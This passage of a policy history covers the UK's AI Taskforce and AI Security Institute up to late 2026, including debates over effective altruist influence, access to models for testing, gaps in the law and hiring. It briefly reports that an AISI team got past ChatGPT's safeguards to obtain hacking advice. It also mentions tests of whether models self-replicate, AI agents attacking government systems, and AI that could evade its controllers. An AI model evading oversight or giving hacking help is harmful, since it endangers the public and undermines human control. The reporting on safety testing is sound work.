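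The explanation most flattering to the people who gave the career advice is that work in earlier years laid the groundwork, and there is some truth in it. The 2021 AI strategy had already mentioned the risk from non-aligned artificial general intelligence. In June 2021, in an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, Mercer had publicly urged ministers to put extreme risks "at the very heart" of their AI and resilience strategies. Cambridge researchers, including Whittlestone, had explained to a parliamentary committee how to define and classify such risks (Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, *Written evidence (RSK0063)*). So when Sunak became interested, the idea was already respectable in Whitehall.

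Yet two years after the strategy, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, and Donelan had recruited him only after ChatGPT. The groundwork may have changed how ministers talked, but it had not produced a team that could test a model. It was more useful in supplying people to hire. To get a working research group within five months, a prime minister has to hire people who have already thought about the problem, and in 2023 a large share of them belonged to a small community of AI safety researchers, many of them American.

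The four explanations are fairly compatible. ChatGPT's release determined the timing, and Sunak decided the scale. Company executives and safety researchers then had a lot of influence over the focus on extreme risks. There is little evidence that career officials who had joined early because of AI shaped any of this, although officials' contributions are always hard to see. Starmer and Andy Burnham both later kept the institute, which limits how much credit Sunak alone should get.

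### The argument over effective altruist influence

The community that supplied so many of the experts had critics. The best-known account of its influence in Britain is Laurie Clarke's 2023 POLITICO article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who think AI might destroy humanity. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* said POLITICO's reporting tracked the growing influence of organisations linked to effective altruism on AI policy in Britain and the United States.

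The Taskforce's own announcements show that the longtermist network was well represented but not in control. The Taskforce's first partners included Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both of which Open Philanthropy, later CLTR's main donor, had funded. Another was ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and act without human help. Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. But the board also included the director of GCHQ, two other national security officials and a senior family doctor, and the partners included a security firm and a group working on the social effects of AI.

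The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaign group's dossier, focused more on money. Its example was Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak organise the summit and was vice-chair of the Taskforce's board. Clifford had taken a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, a company he co-founded, which had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. The public had a right to know about this connection, but it does not show that Clifford did DeepMind a favour. The government replied that Taskforce appointments had to comply with the government's ordinary rules on conflicts of interest.

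These accusations imply different outcomes. If people worried about extinction had captured the policy, Britain should have ended up with strict rules for the companies building the most advanced systems, whereas the companies should have avoided such rules if they had captured it. The companies agreed to voluntary tests, and in May 2024 AISI's chair was still describing early or very broad regulation as a danger to innovation. This outcome suits the companies better, but it also suits any government that wants investment and dislikes passing laws, so it does not prove capture by the companies either.

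The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that in 2023 fears about the distant future often overshadowed the harm that corporate control of AI was already doing, and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. Before the summit, critics objected to its short guest list and its gloomy focus on hypothetical dangers, Gill reported in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*. Gill thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

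CDEI's record helps test the complaint. In 2021, two years before the Taskforce existed, ministers rejected the transparency duty CDEI had proposed. They made a narrower version mandatory in 2024, after Bletchley. Ministers were already slow to deal with present harms before they took up extreme ones, so the summit cannot be the main reason for the delay. It may still have taken time and political interest away from other issues, and Gill's critics had a fair point about who attended.

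Worries about long-term and present-day AI risks have since moved closer together. In 2026 AI agents from American companies attacked or probed government systems in several countries. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, still describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm today, such as a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting. But a cyber attack by a badly controlled AI system belongs in both categories, much as Brundage had expected when he said the line between short-term and long-term policy was not firm.

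### AISI and the law in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) took its present name on 14 February 2025. By spring 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, according to a *New York Times* report by Satariano and Mozur that *Asharq Al-Awsat* carried in Arabic. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). AISI's budget would then be about $80 million a year, so the £360 million must cover several years.

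The money buys expertise. Satariano and Mozur describe an AISI team that took about six hours to get past the safeguards of the latest version of ChatGPT and obtain advice on hacking. The team's leader, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after graduating from Harvard. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and it published results six days after the company announced the model.

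AISI relies on companies to let it test their models. In September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to a later version, Mythos 5.1. The press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he admitted that a country relying on others' technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

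None of this has a basis in law yet. Starmer's government promised an AI bill, but none had appeared by the time Burnham replaced him (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can get round or disable the authorities meant to control it (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support, which this one lacked.

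Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, partly because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought he was overstating this because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued rather than being forbidden to train. Narayan's tone changed on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that he had offered no new power, timetable or duty on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

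The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs mostly from the governing party, was blunter in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to stop a company releasing a model and of any duty to report incidents. It also praised AISI's research. After three years, then, the institute is very good at finding problems but has no power to make anyone fix them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

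At the end of November AISI showed how much influence it can have without such powers. Its leaders, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned Burnham about the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control it. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on AI safety, a "Manchester Compact". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI would also publish proposals for international standards.

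It is unclear how far officials changed Andy Burnham's mind about AI with the letter. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) collects views from commentators, according to whom AI had seemed a minor concern for him when he took office in July. One of them, Tom Ough, thought it had taken the letter and a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to make him care. The attack came days before the letter, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, so nobody can say which mattered more. The letter was still the kind of opportunity the 2017 advice was aimed at, and one of the letter's two signatories had come up through the civil service.

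### Jobs for a newcomer

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hires very differently from the rest of the civil service. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Applicants for its other jobs skip most of the tests. Neither group has to tell the carefully structured stories that earn marks elsewhere in the civil service. Technical staff get a "technical talent allowance" on top of a civil service salary, which helps AISI compete with companies.

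Nationality matters much less for researchers than it used to. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while applicants for its policy and operations jobs have to meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Some posts also require security vetting. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest requires ten or more, so researchers who have just arrived may be unable to take some jobs.

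There are few openings. On 23 November 2026, AISI's careers page showed one vacancy, for an engineer to work on the institute's workplace technology. AISI's needs change from month to month, so one day's list is a poor guide to a whole year, but it would be unwise to plan a career around a vacancy there. A month earlier, the *UK Government* page on 80,000 Hours' job board listed ten open government roles, and the board covers subjects such as climate change and animal welfare as well as new technology.

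Newcomers with a strong technical background therefore have a better route into government than anyone described in 2017, if a post is open. Generalists can no longer apply to the two small units that were looking for people without much AI experience in 2019, because neither unit still exists. Their obvious starting points now are the Fast Stream's Government Policy scheme and ordinary junior posts in the Cabinet Office or the business department. Once they are officials, they will probably find more openings than public job pages show, because departments advertise most vacancies only to existing officials. Burnikell, for example, was already an official when he moved into AI.
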